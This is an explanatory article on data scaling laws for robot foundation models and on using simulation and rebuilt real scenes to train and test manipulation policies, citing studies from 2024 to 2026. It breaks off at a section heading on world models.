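Many scaling laws are power laws. This one comes from Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, which the startup published in November 2025:

$$L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $D$ is the amount of pretraining data, and $L(D)$ is the model's error on examples outside its training data. For a robot, the error is usually the average squared difference between the motion the model predicts and the motion a person made in the same situation. The constant $D_c$, which depends on the task and the units, is the amount of data at which the formula gives an error of 1. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how fast the error falls as data increases. Researchers find $D_c$ and $\alpha$ by training the same model on several amounts of data and fitting the formula to the results.

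Suppose $D_c$ is one hour and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Then 100 hours of data give an error of 0.1, and 400 hours give 0.05. In general, multiplying the data by $k$ multiplies the error by $k^{-\alpha}$, so halving the error takes

$$k=2^{1/\alpha}$$

times as much data. That is 4 times as much for $\alpha=0.5$ and 32 times as much for $\alpha=0.2$. Each further halving takes the same factor again, so with an exponent of 0.2, cutting the error to a quarter takes 1,024 times the original data.

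Those two exponents are only illustrations. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, collected or calculated the real ones below.

| What the researchers measured | Exponent | Increase in data that halves it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models' prediction error | 0.076 | about 9,000 times |
| Robots' failure rate, median of 131 experiments | 0.217 | 24 times |
| Robots' failure rate on familiar tasks, mean | 0.389 | 6 times |
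| Robots' failure rate on unfamiliar tasks, mean | 0.155 | about 90 times |
| Points lost by single-task policies in new places or with new objects | 0.446 to 0.844 | 2.3 to 4.7 times as many places or objects |

Sartor and Thompson conclude that robots improve notably faster with scale than language models do. But the exponents aren't really comparable, because the first row is for predicting the next token and the others are for finishing a task. A language model can never eliminate all of its error, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Language models became useful through error reductions of much less than half.

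### The evidence in 2024

Sartor and Thompson searched 327 papers on robot foundation models and on language models used in robotics. Only 13 percent of the papers contained any test of scale, and just one tested the amount of computation. For each experiment that varied the number of demonstrations, they fitted

$$\text{failure rate}=\left(\frac{A}{D}\right)^{\alpha}+E,$$

where $A$ plays the role of $D_c$, and $E$ is the failure rate that would remain with unlimited data.

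This formula fitted much better than a straight line, but that is fairly weak evidence for it because many of the experiments had only three data points. The formula has three adjustable numbers, so it can pass through almost any three points that fall and then level off. Sartor and Thompson also left out the 13 percent of curves with exponents outside the range from 0 to 1, which would include any case where more data made the robot worse. In the median experiment, the largest dataset was only ten times the size of the smallest.

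The median best success rate in these papers was 70 percent. Even if the median exponent of 0.217 is right, cutting the failure rate from 30 percent to 1 percent would take about six million times as much data.

The last row of the table comes from a more careful experiment. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) studied pouring from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on a mouse pad. The team used UMI grippers to record 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each place. They trained policies on different subsets of the demonstrations and tested them in eight new places with new objects. Testers scored each step of a task from 0 to 3 without knowing which policy was running. Across all its experiments, the team ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot.

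The number of places mattered much more than the number of demonstrations. A policy trained on about 460 pouring demonstrations from 4 places earned 59 percent of the available points, while one trained on the same number from 32 places earned 77 percent. Adding demonstrations in the same places with the same objects stopped helping quite early. With 16 places and four objects in each, a policy trained on 200 pouring demonstrations earned 76 percent of the points, and one trained on 6,400 earned 73 percent.

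The researchers recommended recording in as many places as possible, with one new object and about 50 demonstrations in each. To test this advice, four people spent an afternoon recording two new tasks in 32 places. The resulting policies folded towels in new places 87.5 percent of the time and unplugged chargers 90 percent of the time. The fitted curve predicts that earning 99 percent of the points on the mouse task would take 1,191 places, but the team did not test this prediction.

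A power law held for variety, at least from 1 to 32 places, and was fairly steep. But each policy could do only one task. The researchers left out generalization to new tasks because they thought it would take data from thousands of tasks.

### GEN-0

Generalist AI had data from far more tasks. It trained GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of people and robots handling objects in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, and it was adding 10,000 hours a week. Its computers could process 6.85 years of recordings in a day of training, so one pass through all the data would take about four and a half days.

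Generalist AI first varied the size of the model and measured each model's prediction error on a long task that was absent from the training data. Models with one billion parameters stopped improving early in training, which the company calls "ossification", while models with six and seven billion kept improving. Language researchers had seen the same effect, but only in models with about 10 million parameters. The company thinks the difference arises because physical skill takes a larger network than language does. However, the policies that poured water in 2024 had only about 400 million parameters, so if there is a threshold, it probably applies to absorbing very varied data rather than to learning any particular skill.

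Next, the company pretrained models on different fractions of its data, then fine-tuned each one on 16 sets of tasks at once, including building with Lego and packing fast food. More pretraining data lowered the prediction error on all 16. The power law above describes these results, with $D$ as the number of recorded motions. Generalist AI used it to predict how well a model would sort, button and hang clothes after pretraining on a billion recorded motions.

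It then tested the models on real robots, with evaluators who did not know which model they were watching. The pretraining data and the task data came from different people in different places, so a model could not do well by remembering the test setting. With 5.6 hours of task data, models with more pretraining succeeded more often. Pretraining helped most where task data was scarce, but the best results, with success rates of up to 99 percent on some tasks, took both the full pretraining and more than 550 hours of task data. The company has since built the successors GEN-1 and GEN-1.5.

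Generalist AI also says that the quality and diversity of data matter more than its volume. To test this, it compared models pretrained on eight datasets from three partner companies, which ranged from specific tasks to people doing whatever they liked. The results don't strongly support the company's conclusion, because the best dataset gave a prediction error less than 5 percent lower than the worst. If the exponent were 0.2, a developer could get the same improvement from about 25 percent more data. The company does not report how many hours each dataset contained, so volume may explain part of the difference.

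### Tests on real robots in 2026

*EgoScale*, from February 2026, looked for a scaling law in human video. The researchers pretrained the same model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, and measured how well it predicted hand and wrist motion in 2,000 videos it had not seen. They fitted a logarithm instead of a power law:

$$L=0.024-0.003\,\ln D$$

Under this formula, each doubling of the data subtracts the same amount from the error, about 0.002. The fit is nearly perfect, but the researchers define $D$ as the number of hours, and at 20,000 hours that would give a negative error, which is impossible for an average of squares. The formula makes sense if $D$ counts thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 to 0.015, which matches a power law with an exponent of about 0.16. Even so, the error would reach zero at around 3 million hours, only three times the size of the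 largest collections in 2026, so the curve must flatten before then.

The team then fine-tuned each model on five tasks for a two-armed robot with human-like hands, such as separating one card from a deck and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. Each task had at most 100 robot demonstrations. The average score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. The scores include partial credit, so 0.71 doesn't mean the robot finished 71 percent of its attempts. For example, a robot that picks up the tongs but never reaches the fruit earns 0.4.

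Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with teleoperated data in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*. They pretrained their model, LingBot-VLA, on between 3,000 and 20,000 hours of data from nine kinds of two-armed robot. Success on 25 tasks rose steadily with more data and showed no sign of leveling off. The trend was similar on each of the three kinds of robot they tested.

Success was still rare on the full benchmark of 100 tasks. The researchers fine-tuned LingBot-VLA and three competing models on 130 demonstrations of each task, then ran 22,500 trials on four kinds of robot. The best version of LingBot-VLA completed 17 percent of its attempts, compared with 13 percent for π0.5 and 7 percent for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6. LingBot-VLA's best version scored 35 percent with partial credit. The benchmark was deliberately varied, and about half of its basic actions were not among the 100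 most common in the training data.

The clearest measurements come from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of UMI recordings, then post-trained on about 10,000 hours of data, mostly from robots. To save compute, Xiaomi limited its scaling tests to 20,000 hours of the UMI data. It gave each model the same post-training, then tested it without further fine-tuning in places it had never seen. The tasks were storing shoes, packing a bag, organizing a table and tidying a sofa.

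| Hours of pretraining on motion | Success | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 26% | 74% |
| 2,500 | 53% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 31% |
| 20,000 | 75% | 25% |

Between 2,500 and 20,000 hours of pretraining data, the failure rate falls with an implied exponent of about 0.3, close to the mean of 0.28 in Sartor and Thompson's collection. At that rate, halving the failure rate takes about ten times as much data. If the trend continued, pretraining on all 100,000 hours would cut the failure rate to about 15 percent.

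### How well prediction error tracks success

Most published scaling laws describe prediction error. Researchers prefer it because a computer can measure it in minutes, while a real-robot test requires people and robots and often takes weeks. But buyers care whether the robot does the job, and a model with lower error is not always better at it.

In one of the 2024 pouring experiments, the team compared two ways of fine-tuning the part of the policy that processes images. Adjusting only a small set of added parameters gave a prediction error of 0.0049, while adjusting all of the parameters gave 0.0060. On the real robot, however, the policy with the higher error earned 90 percent of the points, and the one with the lower error earned 72 percent. In tests with new objects, increasing the number of training objects to 16 raised the error, although the robot did better. In tests that varied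 both places and objects, lower error went with higher scores almost perfectly. The researchers could not find a pattern in the exceptions and used prediction error mainly to catch policies with obvious problems.

The mismatch has two likely causes. A person's recorded motion is often only one of several good ones, so a policy that reaches around the other side of a bottle gets a large error even if its motion would work just as well. The error is also averaged over all the moments in a recording, while a mistake at any one of them can make the task fail. A robot that gets each step of a ten-step task right 90 percent of the time finishes $0.9^{10}$, or 35 percent, of its attempts. At 95 percent per step it finishes 60 percent, and at 99 percent it finishes 90 percent. Modest improvements in the steps can therefore greatly improve success, but a robot that remains bad at one step will keep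 failing however good its average is.

For a related reason, Generalist AI measures prediction error and also checks whether the motions a model samples are close to what the person did. It found that models that do well on both measures tend to respond better to fine-tuning on demonstrations, while models that do badly on prediction error but well on the second measure may suit reinforcement learning.

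Several teams have answered this objection by measuring success, including Wu and colleagues and Xiaomi, who did so on real robots. In *EgoScale*, models with lower error on human video also scored higher on the robot. NVIDIA reports that more human video raised the success rate of its GR00T 2 model from 50 to 70 percent. *Open-HumanWAM*, published in November, reports a scaling law for success itself. The researchers pretrained a world action model on between 100 and 50,000 hours of human video, gave every version the same post-training on robot data, and tested each in simulation. Success in unfamiliar conditions rose in proportion to the logarithm of the hours, and it rose faster when the team added new tasks and scenes along with the hours.

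### Private data and short ranges

The largest collections of robot data are private, and the companies that own them choose the tasks, run the tests and report the results. Outsiders can't repeat the GEN-0 experiments. Blind testing protects against a biased evaluator, but not against a company choosing tasks where its model looks good.

Academic results are more mixed. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) increased the human video a hundredfold, from about 18 hours to 1,850, while keeping the robot data and the amount of training fixed. Success in simulated kitchens rose from 38.3 to 43.8 percent for a VLA and from 39.6 to 45.4 percent for a world action model. With 240 trials per model, a difference of five or six points could be due to chance, although both kinds of model improved.

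Yuan and colleagues also measured which motions improved. On recordings of a real robot, the error in predicting where the wrist moves fell by about a fifth, but predictions of wrist rotation and finger position did not consistently improve. They suspect that software can track a wrist in video well enough but not the small finger adjustments that hold an object. The finger result seems to conflict with *EgoScale*, where a robot performed better after training on finger motion than after training on wrist motion alone. But *EgoScale* used more than ten times as much video, and its formula describes how well the model predicts the motion of *human* hands, so it does not show whether a robot's fingers benefit.

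*Open-HumanWAM* is more encouraging, and its human video is open. Adding 45,900 hours of human video to a fixed 14,600 hours of robot data raised the average success rate on 20 real-robot tasks from 20 to 30.5 percent, without task-specific training. A separate test changed the tablecloth and lighting for four tasks that the robot had learned. The model pretrained on human video succeeded 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for a model without that pretraining.

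The studies also cover fairly narrow ranges:

| Study | Smallest amount | Largest amount | Increase | What the team tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | 3,000 hours | 20,000 hours | 7 times | success on real robots |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | 2,500 hours | 20,000 hours | 8 times | success on real robots |
| *EgoScale* | 1,000 hours | 20,000 hours | 20 times | prediction error, and scores on a real robot |
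| Yuan and colleagues | 18 hours | 1,850 hours | 100 times | prediction error, and success in simulation |
| *Open-HumanWAM* | 100 hours | 50,000 hours | 500 times | success in simulation |

A power law, a logarithm and a curve that is about to level off can look almost the same over a sevenfold range. Language-model researchers have tested their formulas over much wider ranges. OpenAI, for example, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth as much computation.

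An hour of data also differs between studies because they filter their video differently. *Open-HumanWAM* started with about 104,000 hours and removed more than half, because the hands were out of view, the tracking jumped or the person was idle. Yuan and colleagues started with about 18,000 hours and kept roughly a tenth. A developer who applied the *Open-HumanWAM* curve to unfiltered video would overestimate how much that video would help.

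### Larger models

Xiaomi also varied the size of its model while keeping the 20,000 hours of pretraining data fixed. On the same four household tasks, the success rate was 61 percent with 2.6 billion parameters, 75 percent with 5.1 billion and 79 percent with 10.5 billion. Prediction error varied less across model sizes than across amounts of data, so Xiaomi concluded that data was the main limit.

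A larger vision-language model brings more knowledge from the web, even if the robot data stays the same. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps by attaching the same small action network to vision-language models of 2 billion to 552 billion parameters and training only the action network, on the same demonstrations each time. In a simulated test with altered objects and scenes, the largest model succeeded 45 percent of the time, and none of the smaller ones exceeded 31 percent. On a real robot, the largest model plugged in a charger in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with 4 of 10 for a model with 2 billion parameters.

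It isn't clear that size explains the 552-billion-parameter model's better results. Models from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters did about equally well in a simulated kitchen, with success rates between 22 and 26 percent, and one of the 32-billion models did worse than both 2-billion models on the altered scenes. The 552-billion model came from a different developer, DeepSeek, and may have been trained better. It also needed four data-center chips, where the others needed one, and took 216 milliseconds to plan each block of motion, compared with 115 for a small model. That is fast enough for many tasks, but the chips would be expensive for a household robot.

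### Where the comparison with language holds

Robot models resemble language models. More pretraining data lowers the error smoothly, small models stop benefiting before large ones, and a model with more pretraining learns a new task from fewer examples. Variety in the training data also matters for both, as Vedder argued for web pages and the pouring experiments showed for robots.

*HumanScale* (2026) points out that someone has to produce teleoperated data. When language developers needed ten times more text to scale up, it usually already existed. Xiaomi's next halving of failures would take about 200,000 hours of data, or about $20 million at $100 per finished hour, and the one after that would cost $200 million. Large technology companies can afford this, so cost alone does not rule out several more halvings.

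Robotics also lacks a good formula for balancing data, model size and computation. Language developers have had one since 2022, when the Chinchilla project showed that earlier models had been too large for the amount of text they trained on. Robot researchers have mostly varied one of the three at a time. GEN-0's results suggest that one billion parameters is too few for 270,000 hours of data, and Xiaomi's suggest that more than five billion adds little at 20,000 hours, but nobody has published a curve that connects these results.

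Robots also have to be more reliable than chatbots. A person can ask a chatbot again after a mediocre answer, but a robot that drops one plate in four is not useful in a kitchen. Sartor and Thompson note that homes and factories often need success rates above 99 percent. If Xiaomi's curve continued unchanged, reaching 99 percent in unfamiliar homes would take around 800 million hours of pretraining data, which is more than anyone plans to collect. Generalist AI reached 99 percent on some tasks by adding hundreds of hours of data on those tasks, and other developers expect to close the remaining gap with simulation or practice on real robots.

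## 2024 to 2026: simulation for handling objects

An hour of recorded human work costs roughly $100 by the time it is ready for training. *MolmoB0T* (2026), from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), puts the computing cost of an hour of simulated data at $2 to $5.

RL in simulation had worked badly for handling objects, so many developers instead used simulators to generate demonstrations for a policy to imitate. Imitation needs only a check on whether an attempt succeeded, not a reward function.

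### One demonstration, thousands of copies

NVIDIA's researchers used a tool called DexMimicGen to make new demonstrations from recorded ones, and *GR00T N1* (2025) explains the method. A person first steers a simulated robot through a task, such as putting a cup in a bowl. The software cuts the recording into segments that each involve one object, so gripping the cup is one segment and placing it in the bowl is another. It then sets up a new scene with the cup and bowl in different places and adjusts the movements in each segment to match the object's new position. It joins the segments with smooth movements and runs the whole motion in the simulator. If the cup ends up in the bowl, the software saves the run as a new demonstration, and otherwise deletes it.

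Moving a segment takes one formula. Let $T$ stand for a pose, meaning a position and a rotation together. If the object had pose $T_o^{\text{src}}$ in the recording and now has pose $T_o$, a hand that was at $T_e^{\text{src}}$ should go to

$$\widetilde{T}_e = T_o\,(T_o^{\text{src}})^{-1}\,T_e^{\text{src}}.$$

The last two factors give the hand's pose relative to the object in the recording, and multiplying by $T_o$ applies that relative pose at the object's new location. Suppose the cup was at (30, 10), measured in centimeters along and across the table, and the hand was 5 centimeters to its left, at (25, 10). If the new cup is at (50, 40) and rotated a quarter turn counterclockwise, the hand's offset from the cup rotates with it, and the hand goes to (50, 35).

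In *DexMimicGen* (2024), people still record the first demonstrations and can also write the rules that mark where a segment ends, such as the moment the hand touches the object. Some runs fail because the software does not plan around obstacles and the hand hits something. The software deletes those runs, so the finished dataset probably contains less clutter than a real kitchen. The generated demonstrations also repeat the few grips the person used.

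In March 2025, NVIDIA reported that it had generated 780,000 demonstrations in 11 hours, starting from a small number of human ones. They amounted to 6,500 hours of data, while the company had only 88 hours of its own teleoperated data at the time. NVIDIA also said that GR00T N1 performed 40 percent better when trained on both generated and real data than on real data alone. The generated data was less varied than its size suggests, because about 540,000 of the demonstrations showed the same kind of task, moving an object from one place on a table to another, with 54 combinations of plates, baskets, shelves and the like.

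Copying demonstrations is harder for a humanoid that has to walk up to the object. Because the robot must keep its balance, it doesn't follow the planned motion exactly and may stop a few centimeters from where it should. *Zero-HLM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this in simulation by shifting the table and objects by the same amount and running the motion again. The new layout is as valid a training example as the old one. The team turned 45 demonstrations into 4,800, but only 1.8 times as fast as people could have collected them on a real robot. A model trained on this data alone completed 66.7 percent of its attempts at three long tasks on a real Unitree G1, 20 percentage points more than the same model trained on real demonstrations.

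### Mixing simulated and real data

Developers often train on simulated and real demonstrations together, which they call co-training. The main choice is how much weight to give each:

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{real}}$$

Here $L_{\text{sim}}$ and $L_{\text{real}}$ are the policy's average errors on simulated and real data, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. In practice, $\alpha$ is the chance that the computer draws its next training example from the simulated data. Suppose a developer has 50 real demonstrations and 3,000 simulated ones of the same length. If the computer drew at random from all the data combined, only 1.6 percent of the examples would be real. With $\alpha=0.9$, a tenth of them are real, and each real demonstration is drawn nearly seven times as often as each simulated one.

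*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six real tasks, such as moving food from a counter to a sink, closing a cabinet door and pouring a ball from a cup into a bowl. The team had 50 real demonstrations of each task for a robot arm and 20 for a humanoid. Adding simulated data raised the average success rate from about 45 to 83 percent. Some of that data came from scenes built to loosely resemble the real ones, and the rest from an existing collection of 72,000 kitchen demonstrations. The simulated data helped even when it clearly differed from the real data, presumably because the real demonstrations corrected the simulator's errors.

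Adding more simulated data can keep helping some kinds of policy, but not all. In real-robot tests, *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) compared training on equal amounts of real and simulated data with training on a mix that had five times as much simulated data. The extra data raised the success rate of a policy that generates motions by diffusion from 60 to 80 percent on one task and from 30 to 50 percent on another. ACT, a policy with a different design, failed every attempt at both tasks whatever the mix.

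Simulated data also combines well with recordings of people, because simulators supply exact robot motions but artificial images, while the recordings have real images but show a human body instead of a robot's. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes a policy trained on both, then on a small set of real-robot data. The researchers kept total collection time fixed by spending half of the robot time on recording people instead, while a computer generated the simulated data. The success rate was 35 percentage points higher than with the best single source.

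### MolmoBot: no real robot data

Ai2 trained its MolmoBot policies, released in March 2026, without any real robot data. To make each demonstration, a computer picks a ready-made indoor scene, adds objects, and randomizes the lighting, surface textures, friction, weights and camera positions. A conventional planning program then does the task. It starts with a library of possible grips, discards those that would hit something or that the arm can't reach, and moves the arm through fixed stages of approach, grip, lift, carry, lower and release. The program doesn't need vision because it has the exact position of everything in the scene.

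The software adds small random errors to the motion, and if the robot drops the object, the planner starts again, so the policy also learns to recover from mistakes. The software discards failed runs. Failures range from about a fifth of attempts to pick up objects to three quarters of attempts to open drawers and cabinets.

Ai2 generated 1.7 million demonstrations (5,704 hours) this way, in 94,200 environments. This took about 6,500 hours of computing on A100 chips, so each chip ran slightly slower than real time. A simulator for walking can run 2,000 times faster than real time on one chip. Ai2's chips also had to render camera images, and they spent about half their time setting up scenes and tasks. Even so, one chip produced about 2.6 times as much data as one person could by steering a real robot.

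MolmoBot combines a vision-language model of about four billion parameters with a network that produces motions by flow matching. During training, Ai2 froze the image-processing part of the model so that it would not adapt to quirks of simulated pictures. Ai2 tested the policies on a real Franka arm in four rooms at two institutions, giving each policy 30 attempts per room with instructions such as "put the banana in the black bowl". The comparison policies were versions of π0 and π0.5 trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data and then on DROID, a dataset recorded with the same arm. Ai2 also trained π0's network from scratch on the simulated data.

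| Room | MolmoBot | π0's network, simulated data | π0.5 | π0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workroom | 90% | 60% | 27% | 3% |
| Kitchen | 70% | 53% | 63% | 20% |
| Bedroom | 87% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| Office | 70% | 50% | 57% | 13% |
| All four | 79% | 47% | 39% | 9% |

The two versions of π0 offer the most informative comparison because they share a design. Simulated data raised π0's success rate from 9 to 47 percent.

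MolmoBot's lead over π0.5 is harder to interpret. In the kitchen, the camera looked over the robot's shoulder, as it does in most of DROID, and π0.5 did nearly as well as MolmoBot. Much of its weaker performance elsewhere seems to have come from camera positions that were unfamiliar to it but included in MolmoBot's training data. The test also consisted entirely of picking things up and putting them down, the only kind of task in MolmoBot's data for this arm, while π0.5 had learned a far wider range of tasks.

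A policy that Ai2 trained only to open doors succeeded 78 percent of the time in simulation. On a real wheeled robot with two arms, it gripped the handle in four of nine attempts and opened the door in two, although hardware faults affected five of the nine.

Ai2's researchers limit their claims to rigid objects and objects with simple joints, such as doors and drawers, because simulators model these well enough. Understanding AI quotes their list of open problems: tight insertion, cloth, rope, food, liquids and grains.

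### Rebuilding a real scene in a simulator

MolmoBot trained in generic rooms. A developer who knows where a robot will work can instead copy that place into a simulator, train a policy there and run it on the real robot. Roboticists call this real-to-sim-to-real.

The startup World Labs acquired the robotics simulation company SceniX in July 2026 and described its method a week later in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026). The developers first record one real task, including the robot, its cameras, the objects, the surroundings and some demonstrations. They build an interactive simulation from these recordings, using different modeling methods for different things because cables and packaging bend in ways that simple models miss. To check the simulation, they can send the same sequence of commands to the real and simulated robots and compare what happens. This is a demanding test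 because neither robot corrects itself along the way, so small differences can grow. World Labs shows closely matching results for two robot arms packing a box.

The developers then create thousands of variations of the scene by changing its appearance, clutter, physics, camera position and the robot's starting position. The policy trains on these, and further simulated tests show where it is likely to fail before anyone runs it on a real robot. World Labs says its policies learned complex tasks with "zero real-world training data" and worked for hours on real robots. The claim about data is a little generous, because the simulator depends on real recordings of the task.

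Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, had automated much of this a month earlier, starting from a single video. Their software picks one frame and estimates the distance to each point in it. A vision-language model lists the objects. The software cuts out the objects one at a time, filling in the picture behind each, until only the background is left. Another model turns each cutout into a complete 3D shape, which the software places where the object stood. Cabinets and drawers get working joints. The vision-language model then estimates how heavy and slippery each object is, and a physics engine separates any objects that overlap. The process takes about five minutes per object.

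The software can also replace a mug with one of a different shape, rearrange the objects, or propose new tasks for the same scene. The team made demonstrations for these scenes by copying a few human ones, much as NVIDIA had. Trained on simulated data alone, a robot with two arms put a real pot on a stove in 99 percent of attempts. A single arm stacked dishes every time, but its policy started from π0.5, which had already been trained on data from real robots. Adding real data helped on some harder tasks, raising π0.5's success at putting away a marker from 60 to 92 percent.

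Varying the simulated scenes improved success on real robots. Ranawaka and colleagues report average gains of 17 percent from changing the objects, 21 percent from changing the layout and 40 percent from adding related tasks. Training with differently shaped objects raised success on the pot task by 50 points when the real objects were new to the policy. On new layouts of the marker task, a policy trained on varied layouts succeeded only 16 percent of the time, compared with zero for a policy trained on a single layout.

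The simulated data helped much less with tasks it didn't include. After the team fine-tuned π0.5 on simulated demonstrations of 13 tasks, its real-world success rate on those tasks was 45 percent, compared with 28 percent for the version already fine-tuned on DROID. On seven tasks not in the simulated data, the rates were 29 and 26 percent. So far the system handles only scenes laid out like a tabletop.

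### Testing policies in simulation

A rebuilt scene can also replace some real tests, which are slow. Wu and colleagues needed 22,500 real trials to compare four models. Ranawaka and colleagues ran five kinds of policy on seven tasks, both in simulation and on real robots. None of the policies had trained in the simulated scenes. The average correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.911, where 1 would mean that real scores rise in exact proportion to changes in simulated ones.

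A high correlation does not guarantee that the simulator picks the best policy. Suppose three policies succeed 20, 50 and 60 percent of the time on a real robot and 10, 35 and 30 percent of the time in simulation. The correlation is 0.91, but a developer who trusted the simulation would choose the wrong policy. A second measure, the mean maximum rank violation, catches such mistakes:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\;w_{ij}$$

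Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, $N$ is the number of policies, and $w_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulation puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. In the example, the worst mistake is 0 for the 20 percent policy and 10 points for each of the other two, so the average is 6.7 points. Ranawaka and colleagues measured 1.8 points, so their simulator mostly misordered policies that were about equally good.

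This accuracy depends heavily on the simulator. An earlier system, PolaRiS, had a correlation of only about 0.3 on the same test when the policies had not been adapted to the simulator.

Ai2's results show two ways that simulated tests can mislead. They can overrate policies trained in the same simulator. In a simulated test of picking things up, π0's network trained on Ai2's data scored 66 percent and π0.5 scored 18. In the real kitchen, on the related task of moving things into bowls, π0.5 scored 63 percent and the policy trained on Ai2's data scored 53. Simulated tests can also hide differences that matter on hardware. Ai2 trained one version of its policy to output joint positions and another to output changes in joint position. The two versions did about equally well in simulation, but the one that output positions did much better on the real arm.

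### Correcting a simulated policy on the real robot

Fitting parts together is a harder test of simulated contact than putting a banana in a bowl, because the gap between the parts is often a millimeter or less. *SPARR* (Guo, Akinola and colleagues, 2026) selected ten assembly tasks in which policies trained by RL succeeded more than 99 percent of the time in simulation. The same policies succeeded only about 70 percent of the time on a real robot.

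Instead of improving the simulator, the researchers kept each policy as it was and trained a second network on the real robot to correct it. At each moment, the robot adds the two outputs:

$$a_t = a_t^{b} + a_t^{r}$$

Here $a_t^{b}$ is the motion from the simulated policy and $a_t^{r}$ is the correction. The simulated policy uses an estimate of the socket's position that can be off by up to a millimeter. The correcting network doesn't use that estimate and instead receives images from two wrist cameras, force readings and the simulated policy's output, so it can respond to what is in front of the gripper.

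The robot first runs the simulated policy with small random changes until it has 20 successes. The correcting network then practices for half an hour, learning from these successes and its own attempts. It gets a reward of 1 when the part is within 3 millimeters and 5 degrees of its target. Success on the ten tasks rose to between 95 and 100 percent, with 20 trials each. Guo and colleagues report a relative improvement of 38.4 percent, which is a gain of roughly 27 percentage points. A method in which people gave demonstrations and stepped in during practice did about as well.

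A method that started from the same 20 successes but had no simulated policy performed poorly after the same half hour. The simulated policy could be only a rough match for the task. One that had learned only to insert a round peg did not turn a rectangular peg to line it up with the hole. The correcting network learned to do this, and the robot inserted the rectangular peg in all 20 attempts. But the simulated policy has to succeed sometimes, or the robot never earns a reward. The robot must also start with the part firmly in its gripper and be able to detect whether it succeeded.

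### The dispute over simulation

Vedder argued in November 2026 that RL in simulation will make robots much more reliable, as he believes RL did for language models. A language model trained only to imitate text tends to guess confidently, because a plausible guess looks more like the right answer than "I don't know" does, whereas RL scores the outcome. He thinks imitation leaves robots unreliable too, and that people can't keep correcting them by hand for every new task. He is highly confident that developers will rebuild real scenes in conventional simulators, which calculate physics from equations, and run RL there as the post-training stage.

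The evidence for the reliability part of this argument is good. RL has raised success rates in many robot tasks, and SPARR reached the 95 percent that factories typically require. Rebuilding scenes in simulation is also getting easier, at least for tabletops, and a simulator can restart the same scene thousands of times without anyone resetting the objects by hand. RL would still need a reward for each task, but coding agents have begun to write rewards and simulated scenes for jobs such as dropping a used syringe into a disposal box. O'Shei objects that a robot trained this way adapts to the simulator's assumptions, not to the friction, loose gears and sensor noise of a real machine.

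Simulator accuracy is the weakest part of the argument. Early work on sim-to-real transfer showed that RL tends to exploit errors in a simulator. Imitation does so much less, because a demonstration keeps the robot close to a sensible motion. SimFoundry's high correlation therefore only partly supports the argument. It shows that the simulator can rank existing policies, but RL would try motions that none of those policies make, in scenes where a model has only estimated the friction from a picture. The drop from 99 to about 70 percent in the assembly tasks shows how much can go wrong when RL is used for tasks with tight contact.

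Vedder's full recipe also remains largely untested. MolmoBot, SimFoundry and Zero-HLM all used simulation to produce demonstrations for imitation. Guo and colleagues used RL in simulation, but they trained a small policy for each pair of parts rather than a large pretrained model.

Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised MolmoBot, told Understanding AI that his team instead expected "large amounts of diversity in simulation" to overcome the sim-to-real gap. MolmoBot's success in unfamiliar rooms supports this view, but in Ai2's own experiments some kinds of diversity helped more than others. The team trained policies to pick things up, changing one factor at a time. More demonstrations helped. Going from 10 to 100 categories of object helped in simulation but soon stopped helping on the real robot. Spreading 50,000 demonstrations over more environments made little difference.

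These tests suggest that the 94,200 environments mattered less than one would expect from their number. But the tests covered only picking up objects, with 30 real attempts per policy, and each environment already contained several rooms. Variety still seems useful, since varied camera positions probably explain much of MolmoBot's lead over π0.5.

Deepak Pathak of Skild expects a model trained on enough simulated environments and robot bodies to adapt to real ones. Skild has shown this convincingly for walking, with a robot that kept walking after engineers sawed its legs in half. The evidence is thinner for handling objects. Understanding AI praised how well Skild's S1 model learns new tasks from people, but that ability doesn't show how well skills learned in simulation transfer to the real world.

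Both approaches are limited because randomization can vary only what the simulator represents. For example, a simulator that treats every object as rigid cannot simulate a folding towel, however many friction values are used.

Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed doubted that simulation would be enough, mainly because so much of the physics is hard to model. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) describes the gap in physics as much harder to close than the gap in appearance. The experts now seem too pessimistic about moving rigid objects around a table, since a policy trained without real robot data beat models trained on thousands of hours of it. The results so far support their doubts about tight fits, although half an hour of real practice closed most of the performance gap. Their case is strongest for cloth, food and liquids.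 Some developers hope to train a network on video to predict how these materials move, instead of writing the equations.

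## 2025 and 2026: models that predict what will happen next

Nobody has written equations that accurately simulate every towel, sauce and bag of rice, but the web has many videos of people handling them. A world model is a network that learns from recordings to predict how a scene will change. Developers now use world models to generate demonstrations, replace the simulator and help a robot choose its next motion.

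### Two ways to predict a scene

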